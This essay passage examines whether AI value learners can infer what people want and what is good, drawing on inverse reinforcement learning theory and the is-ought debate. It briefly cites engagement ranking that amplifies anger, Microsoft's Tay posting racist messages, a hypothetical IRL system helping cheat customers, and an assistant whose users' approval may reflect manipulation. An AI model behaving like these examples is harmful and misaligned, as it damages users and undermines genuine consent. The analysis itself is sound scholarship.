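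Longer follow-ups make it less clear that non-enrolment is a mistake. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income, once they accounted for people who changed jobs or withdrew their savings when they left. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) found that workers whose employers hadn't enrolled them tended to catch up by saving more later. Some of those who stayed out at first may have had good reasons to wait. So what people do in the first few months under either rule is a poor guide to what they want over a working life.

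Social media companies run something close to a value learner on a very large scale. They predict which posts a person will click on, like or reply to, and show those first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of about 800 users, they compared the tweets the algorithm chose with the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets directly, rather than from memory or a general impression of the site.

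Among political tweets, 62 percent of the algorithm's selection expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the chronological selection, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to the chronological ones. The result comes from one platform at one time, and the gap was mostly in politics. But it is the pattern we would expect if people commonly react to posts they would rather not have seen.

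*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can still misjudge what they want. Each user has an impulsive side, which keeps going whenever the next item is tempting, and a reflective side, which decides whether to continue only when the impulsive side isn't tempted. The platform can measure how long people stay but not which side kept them there.

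In a simplified version, suppose that opening an app gives a woman something worth 4 to her reflective side, such as messages from friends. Each further item she looks at leaves her worse off by 1, because she would rather be doing something else. If she has a one in two chance of continuing on impulse after each item, she looks at one further item on average and comes out 3 ahead. If the platform makes its items more tempting and the chance rises to three quarters, she looks at three and comes out only 1 ahead. At nine tenths, she would look at nine and lose 5 overall, so she deletes the app if she foresees this.

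Up to that point, the platform's figures would have shown a steady improvement. Kleinberg and his co-authors stress that engagement can also rise because the items have become more worthwhile, in which case the longer visits are good for her. The length of a visit doesn't show whether this has happened.

### Who is entitled to call it a mistake?

A sceptic can object that all this evidence favours what people say over what they do, and that what they say is less reliable. It is easy to tell a survey that one ought to save more, and saving is respectable. Perhaps the 21 employees who planned to raise their contributions and didn't were never serious. It is also easy to resolve on Sunday to go to bed early on Tuesday, because on Sunday there is no episode to give up. Milli and colleagues also found a drawback in stated preferences. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger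 and hostility, but it might also have reinforced echo chambers.

This is a good reason not to assume that stated preferences are correct whenever they conflict with behaviour. But it doesn't justify relying on behaviour alone, since the pension default affected what people did without anyone asking them a question. Some evidence also can't be dismissed as mere talk. If the teacher pays for a program that locks her television at eleven, she has spent money to restrict her own later choices, which is hard to explain if she has no objection to her late nights.

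The other objection is that calling a common choice a mistake is paternalism. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, criticise economists who assume that each person has an inner rational self with consistent preferences, and that errors arise when psychology interferes with it. They argue that psychology gives us no good reason to believe in such a self. If they are right, there may be no fact that sleep is "really" worth 10 to the viewer. She would want one thing on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and someone who corrected the second by the first would be choosing which of her preferences should count.

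The objection is more serious for value learning than for medicine. A dentist can say that nearly everyone has bad teeth without overruling anyone's choices, but a system that decides nearly everyone watches too much television is overruling most of its users. A company could also describe any habit it found inconvenient as a bias.

But the objection is a stronger argument against imposing a correction than against looking for one. Suppose the system asks the teacher on Sunday whether she would like autoplay off on school nights, and lets her turn it back on at any time. If she leaves it off and is glad in the morning, her earlier late nights were probably not what she wanted. If she turns it back on every Tuesday and is still glad on Wednesday, the resolution was more likely the mistake. Either way, the system learns something about her that it couldn't have learned from the 73 percent who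 watch.

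## Can behaviour reveal even what people want?

Testing the teacher with the autoplay switch takes more than a record of her choices, because the system also asks how she feels in the morning. A learner that sees only what people do has a harder task. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified part of the difficulty, which they call degeneracy. A reward function that gives every action the same number makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the learner observed. Their rule for choosing among the rewards that fit selects one, but nothing in the behaviour supports that choice over the others.

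### Tonight's pleasure and tomorrow's tiredness

The noisy-choice formula rules out the constant reward, because people who found A and B equally good would split about evenly between them. But a less obvious ambiguity remains when choices have consequences. The share of people who choose an action shows only its long-run value, not how much of that value comes at once and how much later. Suppose the next episode is worth e tonight but lowers tomorrow's reward by c, and people multiply tomorrow's rewards by a discount factor of 0.9. With β = 1, the 62–38 split shows only that e − 0.9c is 0.49. The episode may be worth 0.49 tonight and leave tomorrow's reward unchanged, or be worth 90.49 tonight and lower tomorrow's reward by 100.

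Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends. If a person can be in n situations and has k actions in each, the learner must infer nk rewards. Her behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of her actions in each situation add up to 1. The learner can therefore choose n numbers freely, one for each situation, and still find rewards that fit her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model and not from any one method.

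More varied evidence can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a second group has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, and 80 percent of them watch. Then e − 0.5c is 1.39, and solving the two equations gives e as about 2.5 and c as about 2.2. Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, two sufficiently different discount factors or environments determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that people choose by the formula and the learner knows how much they discount.

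Some recent work aims for less than the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects IRL with economists' models of choice, cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the learner has seen environments that differ enough. When several agents respond to one another, recovering the exact reward may be impossible, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that preserves how the agents would respond. Either result may be enough for forecasting, but a system that advises a school on whether to start lessons later needs to know how much the teacher minds being tired.

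### Any reward fits any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the learner has a correct model of how people turn rewards into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It represents the process as a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's biases as well as her good sense. The paper generously assumes that the learner already has π in full, so it can predict what she would do in every situation. The learner only has to split π into p and R.

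Their first theorem has a one-line proof. One possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, π. Paired with that planner, any reward function fits the behaviour perfectly, so behaviour alone rules none out.

Less extreme planners also disagree about what the 100 viewers want:

| How the viewers choose | R(A) − R(B) | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
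| Noisily, favouring the better option (β = 1) | +0.49 | 62% |
| Noisily, favouring the worse option (β = −1) | −0.49 | 62% |
| With β = 1, but counting tomorrow at half its value | −5.02 | 62% |
| With a 62 percent chance of A, whatever they want | any number | 62% |

(The third row supposes that the episode is worth 6 tonight and sleep 11.02 tomorrow.)

Changing β earlier altered the size of the inferred difference but not its sign, because β was always positive. With β = −1, the same 62 choices imply that going to bed is better. Nobody believes that people generally pick what they like less, but neither these choices nor watching the same people elsewhere would provide evidence against it. A commuter who turns towards her office at every junction may want to get there and plan well, or she may hate the place and reliably plan badly. If the city closed her usual bridge, both explanations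 would predict the same detour. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one about tonight and tomorrow, which a second environment can resolve.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which a real observer might mistake a reward function for its opposite. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the winning pair. Both explanations fit her call, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.

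A system that acts on its inference could do very badly. Adapting an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the system adopts, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible. The system can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

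When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether a learner could do the same. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by K(p, R), the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Any pair that fits the behaviour contains instructions for producing it, since one can run the planner on the reward function. So K(p, R) can't be much smaller than K(π), the length of the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But some useless pairs are hardly any longer than K(π):

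- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with those rewards multiplied by −1.

These are therefore among the simplest explanations. One is that the teacher wants nothing, and another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake.

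The sign flip is an even simpler construction. The planner −p does with R what p would do with −R, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so an account of the teacher that reverses everything she wants is about as simple as the correct one.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character, but only by building that answer into the language. The approach still fails if we measure a program's running time as well as its length.

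Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference. This is a plausible conjecture, but someone might find a shorter theory of human bias, which would leave the sign flip unaffected.

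They describe their result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact, though a hidden one, and other facts might help to reveal it. In the poker example, anyone who could inspect Alice's procedure would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. They acknowledge that the difficulty is knowing what each part of a brain represents.

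### What a wrong model costs

In practice, researchers assume a planner they know is partly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans's example of Alice and her unfinished paper showed how badly this can go when the learner's model leaves out procrastination.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some wrong assumptions about how people choose are harmless. With unlimited data, a learner using the noisy-choice formula ranks every policy correctly whatever positive β it assumes, though it can still misjudge how strong a preference is. If it only needs to find the best policy, people can choose in almost any way, as long as the action they take most often in each situation is the best one. A learner that assumes people choose perfectly has no such guarantee if they depart from perfect choice at all.

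A learner can safely treat the most common action as the best one for the person exactly when that condition holds. It fails for the viewers with present bias, 73 percent of whom watch when sleep is worth more to them. Both results also assume that β is positive, which the sign flip puts in doubt.

No standard model guarantees the right answer if the learner has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are opposites. Any error in the discount factor, however slight, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had supposed that small errors of this kind would do little harm.

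This happens because large rewards and penalties can nearly cancel. Suppose a late night gives a man a reward of 949 tonight and a penalty of 1,000 tomorrow, and his discount factor is 0.95. He counts the penalty as 950, so he prefers going to bed by 1. A learner given the correct penalty but a discount factor of 0.96 counts it as 960, and has to set the reward for the late night at 959 to explain the same choices. With the correct discount factor, those rewards favour staying up by 9.

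A tiny change in behaviour can do the same. If 51 of 100 viewers watch, the learner ranks watching above going to bed, but if 49 do, it reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the noisy-choice formula.

These are worst cases, and people's pleasures and drawbacks rarely cancel as exactly as they do in the example. The paper suggests that a learner might escape some of these cases by considering only certain kinds of reward function, as long as the true one is among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites encouraging experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who used several models of bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but making the models more accurate could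 reduce the errors. Better psychological models are therefore useful, even if nobody can guarantee that a given level of accuracy is enough.

### Saying how wrong each person may be

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not assume a detailed planner. The designer declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible result. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits, so each new demonstrator can only narrow the set.

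Suppose the designer declares that the 100 viewers fall short by at most 0.31 on average. If bed is better by d, the 62 percent who watch each lose d, so d can be at most 0.5. If watching is better, the other 38 percent lose instead, so its advantage can be at most about 0.82. Now suppose the designer adds a group in which only 10 percent watch, with a declared limit of 0.045. Watching can then be better by at most 0.05, and bed by at most 0.45. The limits no longer favour watching, which most of the first group chose, but only because the designer declared the second group more reliable.

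Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators vary enough, this method can come close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even when none of them behaves nearly optimally. They also construct cases in which standard methods keep making a sizeable error. The guarantees hold only if the declared limits never exclude a correct reward function. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, as it did in 2000, so the learner still needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

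### How do people manage it?

Yet people work out what others want every day, often from a few seconds of behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, when a man runs out of a burning building, everyone assumes that he wants to live, and nobody considers that he might want to burn but be acting irrationally.

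People agree less in the cases where value learning most depends on agreement. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The question of whether the teacher's late nights are a lapse or a reasonable pleasure is probably more like this puzzle, where people disagree, than like the fire.

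A learner might also discover people's biases, instead of having a designer list them, if it knows the rewards in some situations. Suppose it knows that for certain viewers the episode is worth 6 and sleep 10, and it sees 73 percent of them watch. With β = 1, it can infer that they count tomorrow at half its value, and then allow for the same bias when interpreting their pension choices. But somebody has to supply those rewards, and people may be more patient about money than about television. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps, and concluded that the approach faced significant practical challenges.

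In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) argue that the assumptions can be fairly weak. The impossibility result applies when the learner assumes nothing, and most IRL goes to the other extreme by assuming near-perfect choice. They propose fixing some features of the decision-maker in advance and learning the rest from data. For example, an analyst could fix what doctors are trying to achieve and learn how flexible each one is or how biased their beliefs are. This is a good way to compare doctors who share a goal. For the viewers at eleven o'clock, the goal is unknown, so the designer would have to fix the biases instead, and Jarrett and colleagues leave the designer to choose which biases to assume.

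### From one value to another

People also know a lot about what others want without seeing any relevant behaviour. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health, whereas a learner limited to behaviour would first have to observe how the cousin responds to a scorpion.

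He proposes that people value many things because of what they lead to, so a learner can infer one value from another. An outcome's value to a person is what it is worth to her in itself plus the difference she believes it makes to everything else she cares about. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −10 and believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 20 percent to 8 percent. Vaccination is then worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. An ordinary IRL learner that observed her getting vaccinated might treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. It would then keep recommending the vaccine after a new strain had made it useless, whereas a learner that had inferred her reason would stop.

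This improves on treating each want separately, especially for events that nobody has lived through. De Font-Reaulx presents it as a way to extend known values to new cases, and accepts that behaviour underdetermines values. His formula cannot detect a sign flip. If Miriam rated flu at +10, it would put vaccination at −1.2, and a planner that favoured the worse option would still send her for the injection. The learner needs some values with the right sign before it can infer the rest, and De Font-Reaulx relies on prior information about people's values and beliefs for these.

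### Do organisms have the same problem?

Boorse admits that an organism's behaviour also fits several goals at once, but the goals he considers mostly coincide. A heart that pumps well is good for the animal and usually good for its genes, and the choice of goal matters only in odd cases such as the prairie dog's warning call. The reward functions that fit a person's behaviour, however, include exact opposites.

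Boorse can also exclude opposite goals by definition. On his account, an organism's goals are the results that its adjustments tend to bring about, so a spider that keeps finding food can't be aiming to starve. Designers of value learners can't borrow his goals of survival and reproduction, because people want many other things too. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar objection to explaining biases as sensible shortcuts for the conditions in which humans evolved. Such explanations assume that human goals roughly match what evolution selected for, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann consider certainly false.

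A designer could instead borrow the definition and say that a person wants whatever her behaviour tends to bring about. That would exclude β = −1. But it would also mean that the teacher wants all her late nights, however much she regrets them, and that the result of any mistake a person keeps making is something she wants.

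## If we knew what people want, would we know what is good?

Suppose a value learner could infer wants perfectly. It could infer exactly how much the teacher wants to watch the next episode, how much she wants to be rested in the morning, and which of her evenings were slips. It would still have to get from "she wants this" to "this is good". David Hume and G. E. Moore each gave an argument that bears on this step. The arguments are different, although writers on AI sometimes call Hume's by the name Moore gave his own.

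### Hume on inference, Moore on meaning

In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a single paragraph of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume noted that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, such as that God exists or that people behave in certain ways, and then move without comment to statements about what ought to be. An "ought" expresses a new relation, so he wanted these writers to explain how they could deduce it from statements that don't contain it, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". He expected readers who paid attention to this step to reject all the popular systems of morality. Someone who argues that watching is good because 62 of 100 people want to watch moves from "is" to "ought" in the same way.

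Moore's 1903 argument is about what the word "good" means. If it meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But people understand the question and disagree about the answer, so the two words differ in meaning. Moore thought every definition of "good" would fail this test because goodness, like the colour yellow, has no parts for a definition to list. He called the mistake of defining goodness as something else the naturalistic fallacy.

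One definition of "good" that Moore tested was "what we desire to desire", which is close to what a person endorses. The teacher wants to want an early night. We can still ask whether it is good that she does, and the answer may be no if she thrives on seven hours' sleep and the late episode is her one hour with her husband. Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire might be good, but that would be a discovery about good things, not a definition of the word.

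Someone who thinks that "good" means "wanted" rejects Moore's argument, and can infer "good" from "wanted" as easily as "unmarried" from "bachelor". Moore himself thought that some statement like "pleasure alone is good" might be true. Anyone who accepts such a statement can use it as a premise to reason from facts about pleasure to conclusions about what is good, without breaking Hume's rule.

### All New Zealanders ought to be shot

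Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that "no ought from an is", a common summary of Hume's point, is false if taken strictly. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out Prior's argument as a dilemma. From "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that at least one of two things is true: the English commonly drink tea, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that conclusion is a moral claim, we have deduced a moral claim from a non-moral one. If it isn't, we can combine it with "Tea-drinking is not common in England" and deduce, from two non-moral premises, that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral claim.

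Nobody could learn how to treat New Zealanders in this way, and philosophers have tried to say exactly why. Pigden argued in 1989 that the first argument's validity does not depend on its moral words. We could replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and it would still be valid.

Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, restates the rule instead. No valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a *relevantly* normative conclusion, meaning one that tells us what ought to happen in the situations the premises describe. To prove this, he pairs each way the world might be with each standard for deciding what to do. Here is a small version for the teacher:

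| | Standard: do what you want | Standard: get enough sleep |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to watch | watch | go to bed |
| She wants to sleep | go to bed | go to bed |

A purely factual statement can remove a row but never a column. If we learn that she wants to watch, we can remove the bottom row, which leaves two conflicting standards. We can't use that fact to choose between them by a valid argument, because the conclusion must be true wherever the premise is, and the premise is true under both standards. Prior's method would let us conclude that she either wants to watch or ought to watch, but that conclusion excludes only the bottom row, which the premise had already removed.

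If we learn instead that she wants to sleep, the answer in both remaining cells is that she should go to bed. This seems to give us an "ought" after all, but only because the table covers just two standards. Singer counts every possible standard, including ones under which people should stay up regardless of what they want.

Woods and Maguire (2017), in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, object that philosophers disagree about which combinations are possible. John Searle argued in 1964 that anyone who says "I promise to give you five bucks" in the right circumstances is under an obligation, simply because of what promising is. If he is right, we must drop every combination in which a person promises and has no obligation. But then "she made a promise" no longer fits every standard, so Singer's theorem survives only because his test classes a plain report of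 what somebody did as normative. Woods and Maguire add that the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to ethics. If we replaced the standards with octopuses, the same proof would show a gap between ordinary facts and facts about a favoured octopus.

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell gives a version of the law with an exception. She calls a statement normative if we can make it false just by changing which possible situations count as ideal. She proves that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if their truth guarantees the conclusion whichever situations count as ideal. Prior's disjunction falls under this exception, and so do some more useful arguments. If "ought" implies "can", and a nurse cannot leave her night shift, then it is false that she ought to be in bed. Facts about people can therefore rule out some duties, but by Russell's theorem they cannot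 by themselves show which of two things a person ought to do when she can do either.

The same theorem covers several less controversial gaps. Nobody can deduce a universal claim from particular cases, or a claim about the future from claims about the past, except in similarly special circumstances. Pigden points out that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about the future. The is–ought gap therefore doesn't support the view that claims about value are neither true nor false.

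### As honest as the average person

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Singer's rule to AI and use Moore's term, the naturalistic fallacy, for breaking it. They write that "few people tell the truth" doesn't imply that not telling the truth is ethical. They call a system's alignment "mimetic" if the system imitates what people do, choose or say about values, and "anchored" if its designers tie its behaviour to something they consider valuable in itself, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine might be only as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when an armed madman asks where your spouse is.

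Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned by imitating people on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it began sending similar messages itself until Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers also learned by watching people, and it learned the considerate habit of keeping to the right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. The wheelchair's considerate behaviour depended partly on which pedestrians the researchers chose, much as a laboratory's normal range depends on which people it judges healthy enough to include.

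IRL is less crude than Tay because it tries to infer the wants behind behaviour and doesn't have to copy the behaviour itself. If a salesman lies to avoid embarrassment, a system that has inferred this could look for an honest way to spare him. But if he wants to cheat his customers, the system would infer that too, and might be better at cheating them than he is. IRL still has to infer what is good, but from people's wants instead of their actions.

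An anchor supplies the missing normative premise without deriving it from facts, so the premise needs its own defence. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose a test in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, under which a person's reasons for an action must be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. We can learn from observation how shops would respond, but not that failing the test makes the theft wrong.

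### Does assuming a utility function close the gap?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) considers a reply that would appeal to many engineers. Instead of deriving values from behaviour, they could assume that each person has a utility function, which ranks outcomes on a single numerical scale, and use behaviour to estimate the numbers. Spizzirri answers that this moves the gap between facts and values without closing it, because the assumption is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice.

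That answer combines two assumptions. The first, that the teacher's wants fit on one scale, is a psychological claim, which may be false but isn't an "ought". The second, that a system should try to raise her score on that scale, is normative. Designers commit to the second when they tell a system to maximise the reward it has learned, and no estimate of her scores can support it. Spizzirri is right about that much. Moving the gap between "is" and "ought" may still be worthwhile, because an assumption is easier to challenge once it is written down.

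Spizzirri also rejects the psychological assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A designer could respect this by scoring each value separately and discarding an option only if another scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. But the system must eventually choose among the remaining options, and for that it needs a set of weights, an arbitrary rule or a human decision. If the teacher's hour with her husband and her pupils' need for an alert teacher have no common measure, her past choices show what she did when they conflicted, but not that she struck the right balance.

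Spizzirri adds that any fixed description of values will stop fitting as AI systems change the world. For example, developers might train an assistant to get consent before doing anything important. Over time, its users might come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. Their explicit approval may then no longer show that they haven't been manipulated.

The "trap" in the title is that the remedies for these three difficulties undermine one another. Richer data about people might help to bridge the gap, but it will also reveal values that conflict. Separate scores can represent the conflict only as long as the values keep their meaning. Collecting new data as meanings change only produces more facts. Spizzirri blames what he calls closure, the point at which a description of values stops responding to the process it governs. He would rather build systems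 whose values keep developing through interaction with people, although he leaves open whether anyone can build them. He also accepts that he hasn't proved that every fixed description must fail.

His proposal may help with changing circumstances, but it doesn't answer Hume. A system that keeps revising its values needs a way to tell improvements from corruptions. A record of past revisions can't provide one, for the same reason that a record of choices can't.

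### "It is good for people to get what they want"

The argument about the teacher becomes valid if we add the premise that it is good for people to get what they want. The argument is then that she wants to watch, so it is good for her to watch. Hume's rule doesn't count against this, but the added premise has to be defended, and it isn't a fact about behaviour.

The premise we need is that she should get what she wants. This also differs from the harmless remark that if she wants to be rested, she ought to go to bed. In everyday speech, that often means only that going to bed is a way of getting rested, which a learner can work out if it knows what causes what.

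Kim, Donaldson and Hooker call a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values, self-defeating, because most people cheat a little and people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. This objection is strong if "our values" means our typical behaviour, weaker if it means what we want, and weaker still if it means what we endorse, because many people who cheat a little would not defend cheating.

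Wants can be objectionable too. The Moral Machine, a website from MIT's Media Lab, has collected more than 30 million answers from over 180 countries about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Researchers used the answers to infer how much people value different kinds of potential victims. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, ask what would happen in a culture that cared less about an ethnic minority. Cars designed to follow that culture's preferences would reproduce the bias. Designers could prevent this by leaving ethnicity out of the scenarios, but that would be their own ethical choice, and the resulting model would no longer describe the culture accurately.

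The premise also gives no guidance when wants conflict. Suppose our 100 viewers share one television, and 62 want the next episode while 38 want silence so they can sleep. We could side with the majority, add up how strongly each person feels, or give the sleepers priority because they have more to lose. Each method needs a further normative premise. To warn against simply siding with the majority, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker recall that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote.

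Subjectivists about value accept some version of the premise. They think that what is good for a person ultimately depends on her own attitudes, so nothing could be good for the teacher if she wouldn't care about it under any conditions. If they are right, a learner that knew her mind completely would have most of what it needs to work out what is good for her. Subjectivists still have to say which attitudes count. The smoker who falsely believes that smoking does negligible harm wants a cigarette, but might not want it if he knew the truth. Many subjectivists therefore appeal to what a person would want if she were well informed and had thought it over. That makes the learner's task harder, because nobody has observed what the teacher would choose if she were fully informed.

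For a system that helps one person with her own affairs, subjectivism is the most promising way to get from what she wants to what is good for her. It is less useful for deciding whether she may keep the neighbours awake. Her behaviour could also never confirm subjectivism, because someone who thinks rest is good for her whether or not she cares about it can accept every fact the system has collected and still reject subjectivism.

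### Could goodness be something we discover?

Moore's argument threatens this kind of bridge only if it shows that being good and being wanted on reflection are different properties. Moral naturalists, who hold that goodness is part of the natural world, deny that it shows this. People could once sensibly ask whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, because the words differ in meaning, and the answer turned out to be yes. "Is what we want on reflection good?" might be open in the same way. A naturalist can agree with Moore that "yellow" does not mean light vibrations and still hold that yellow may be light vibrations.

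The theorems about Hume's gap leave this possibility open. Woods and Maguire note that an earlier barrier theorem, which Gillian Russell and Greg Restall proved, is consistent with every ethical property being identical to some natural one. Pigden makes a related point about the popular view that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones, so that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. Even if this view is necessarily true, it isn't a truth of logic, so we couldn't derive the moral facts from the non-moral ones by logic alone.

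Naturalism gives a value learner only limited help. Chemists could collect water and analyse it before they knew its composition. To investigate goodness in the same way, researchers would need some cases that they already recognised as good, and a record of choices doesn't label any choices as good. Some naturalists instead look for a standard in what is natural for a species. Spizzirri grants that if there are objective moral facts, alignment becomes a problem of estimating them. But philosophers who believe in such facts disagree about what they are, and we don't know how to check whether an estimate reflects those facts or only the biases of the people who supplied the data.

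Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a new open question for anyone who believes in moral facts. Even if we knew, as a fact about the world, what we ought to do, we would still have to decide what to do. Whether or not this is true of people, it is plainly true of machines, because a system could store an accurate list of good outcomes and be designed to ignore it.

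### Evidence instead of proof

The barrier theorems concern deduction, but people reach few important conclusions by deduction. A forecaster can have excellent reasons to expect rain even though no record of past weather entails it. Singer says that his result doesn't cover this kind of reasoning. Perhaps facts about what people want can support conclusions about what is good without proving them.

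*Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, defends this possibility. If you see that an old man has collapsed and is in pain, you seem justified in thinking that something bad has happened and that you ought to help. The philosopher William Frankena would have said that you were relying on an unstated moral principle. The article replies that the simple principles people suggest, such as "injurious acts are wrong", are usually false as they stand, since some punishments that injure may be permissible. It also argues that not every inference can need a further principle, because we would then need another principle to connect that one to the conclusion, and so on without end.

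This is a good defence of the passer-by, who can be right to help without having any theory. But if an engineer builds a system to choose actions based on what people want, the system must contain some rule for doing so, whether she writes the rule or training produces it. We can then reasonably ask why anyone should trust that rule.

Suppose a learner assigns a probability of one half to the late episode being good for the teacher, then finds out that she wants to watch it. If people are twice as likely to want a thing when it is good for them as when it isn't, the probability rises to two thirds. If late-night television is a temptation, and people are twice as likely to want it when it is bad for them, the probability falls to one third. Her want supports opposite conclusions in the two cases, and the learner can't find out which case it is in by collecting more wants.

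A value learner has no independent measure of goodness to check its guesses against. Doctors can try a new test on patients whose condition they have already established by other means, and a forecaster can wait for tomorrow's weather. The learner can later ask the person it learns from whether she regrets what she did, which is often sensible, but someone must first assume that regret is a better guide to what is good than desire. This assumption is more modest than the premise that it is always good to get what one wants, since it allows for exceptions and can be combined with other evidence.

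Magnus and Mandle, in *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There and What Kind Ought There Be?*, argue that logic doesn't determine where normative assumptions belong. We can describe reasoning from facts to an "ought" as relying on a normative premise, or as following a rule of inference that allows the step directly. They treat the choice as practical and think it may differ from one inquiry to another. In value learning, a good practical reason to insist on the premise is that people can read and dispute it more easily than a rule inside a trained network.

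John Wentworth and David Lorell claim to offer a more direct route in their post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People often discover that they were wrong about their own values, for example when they get what they thought they wanted and are disappointed. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals are evidence from which people learn what they value. In their example, a diner tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. He then hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises his estimate again, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were, so he partly discounts the disgust.

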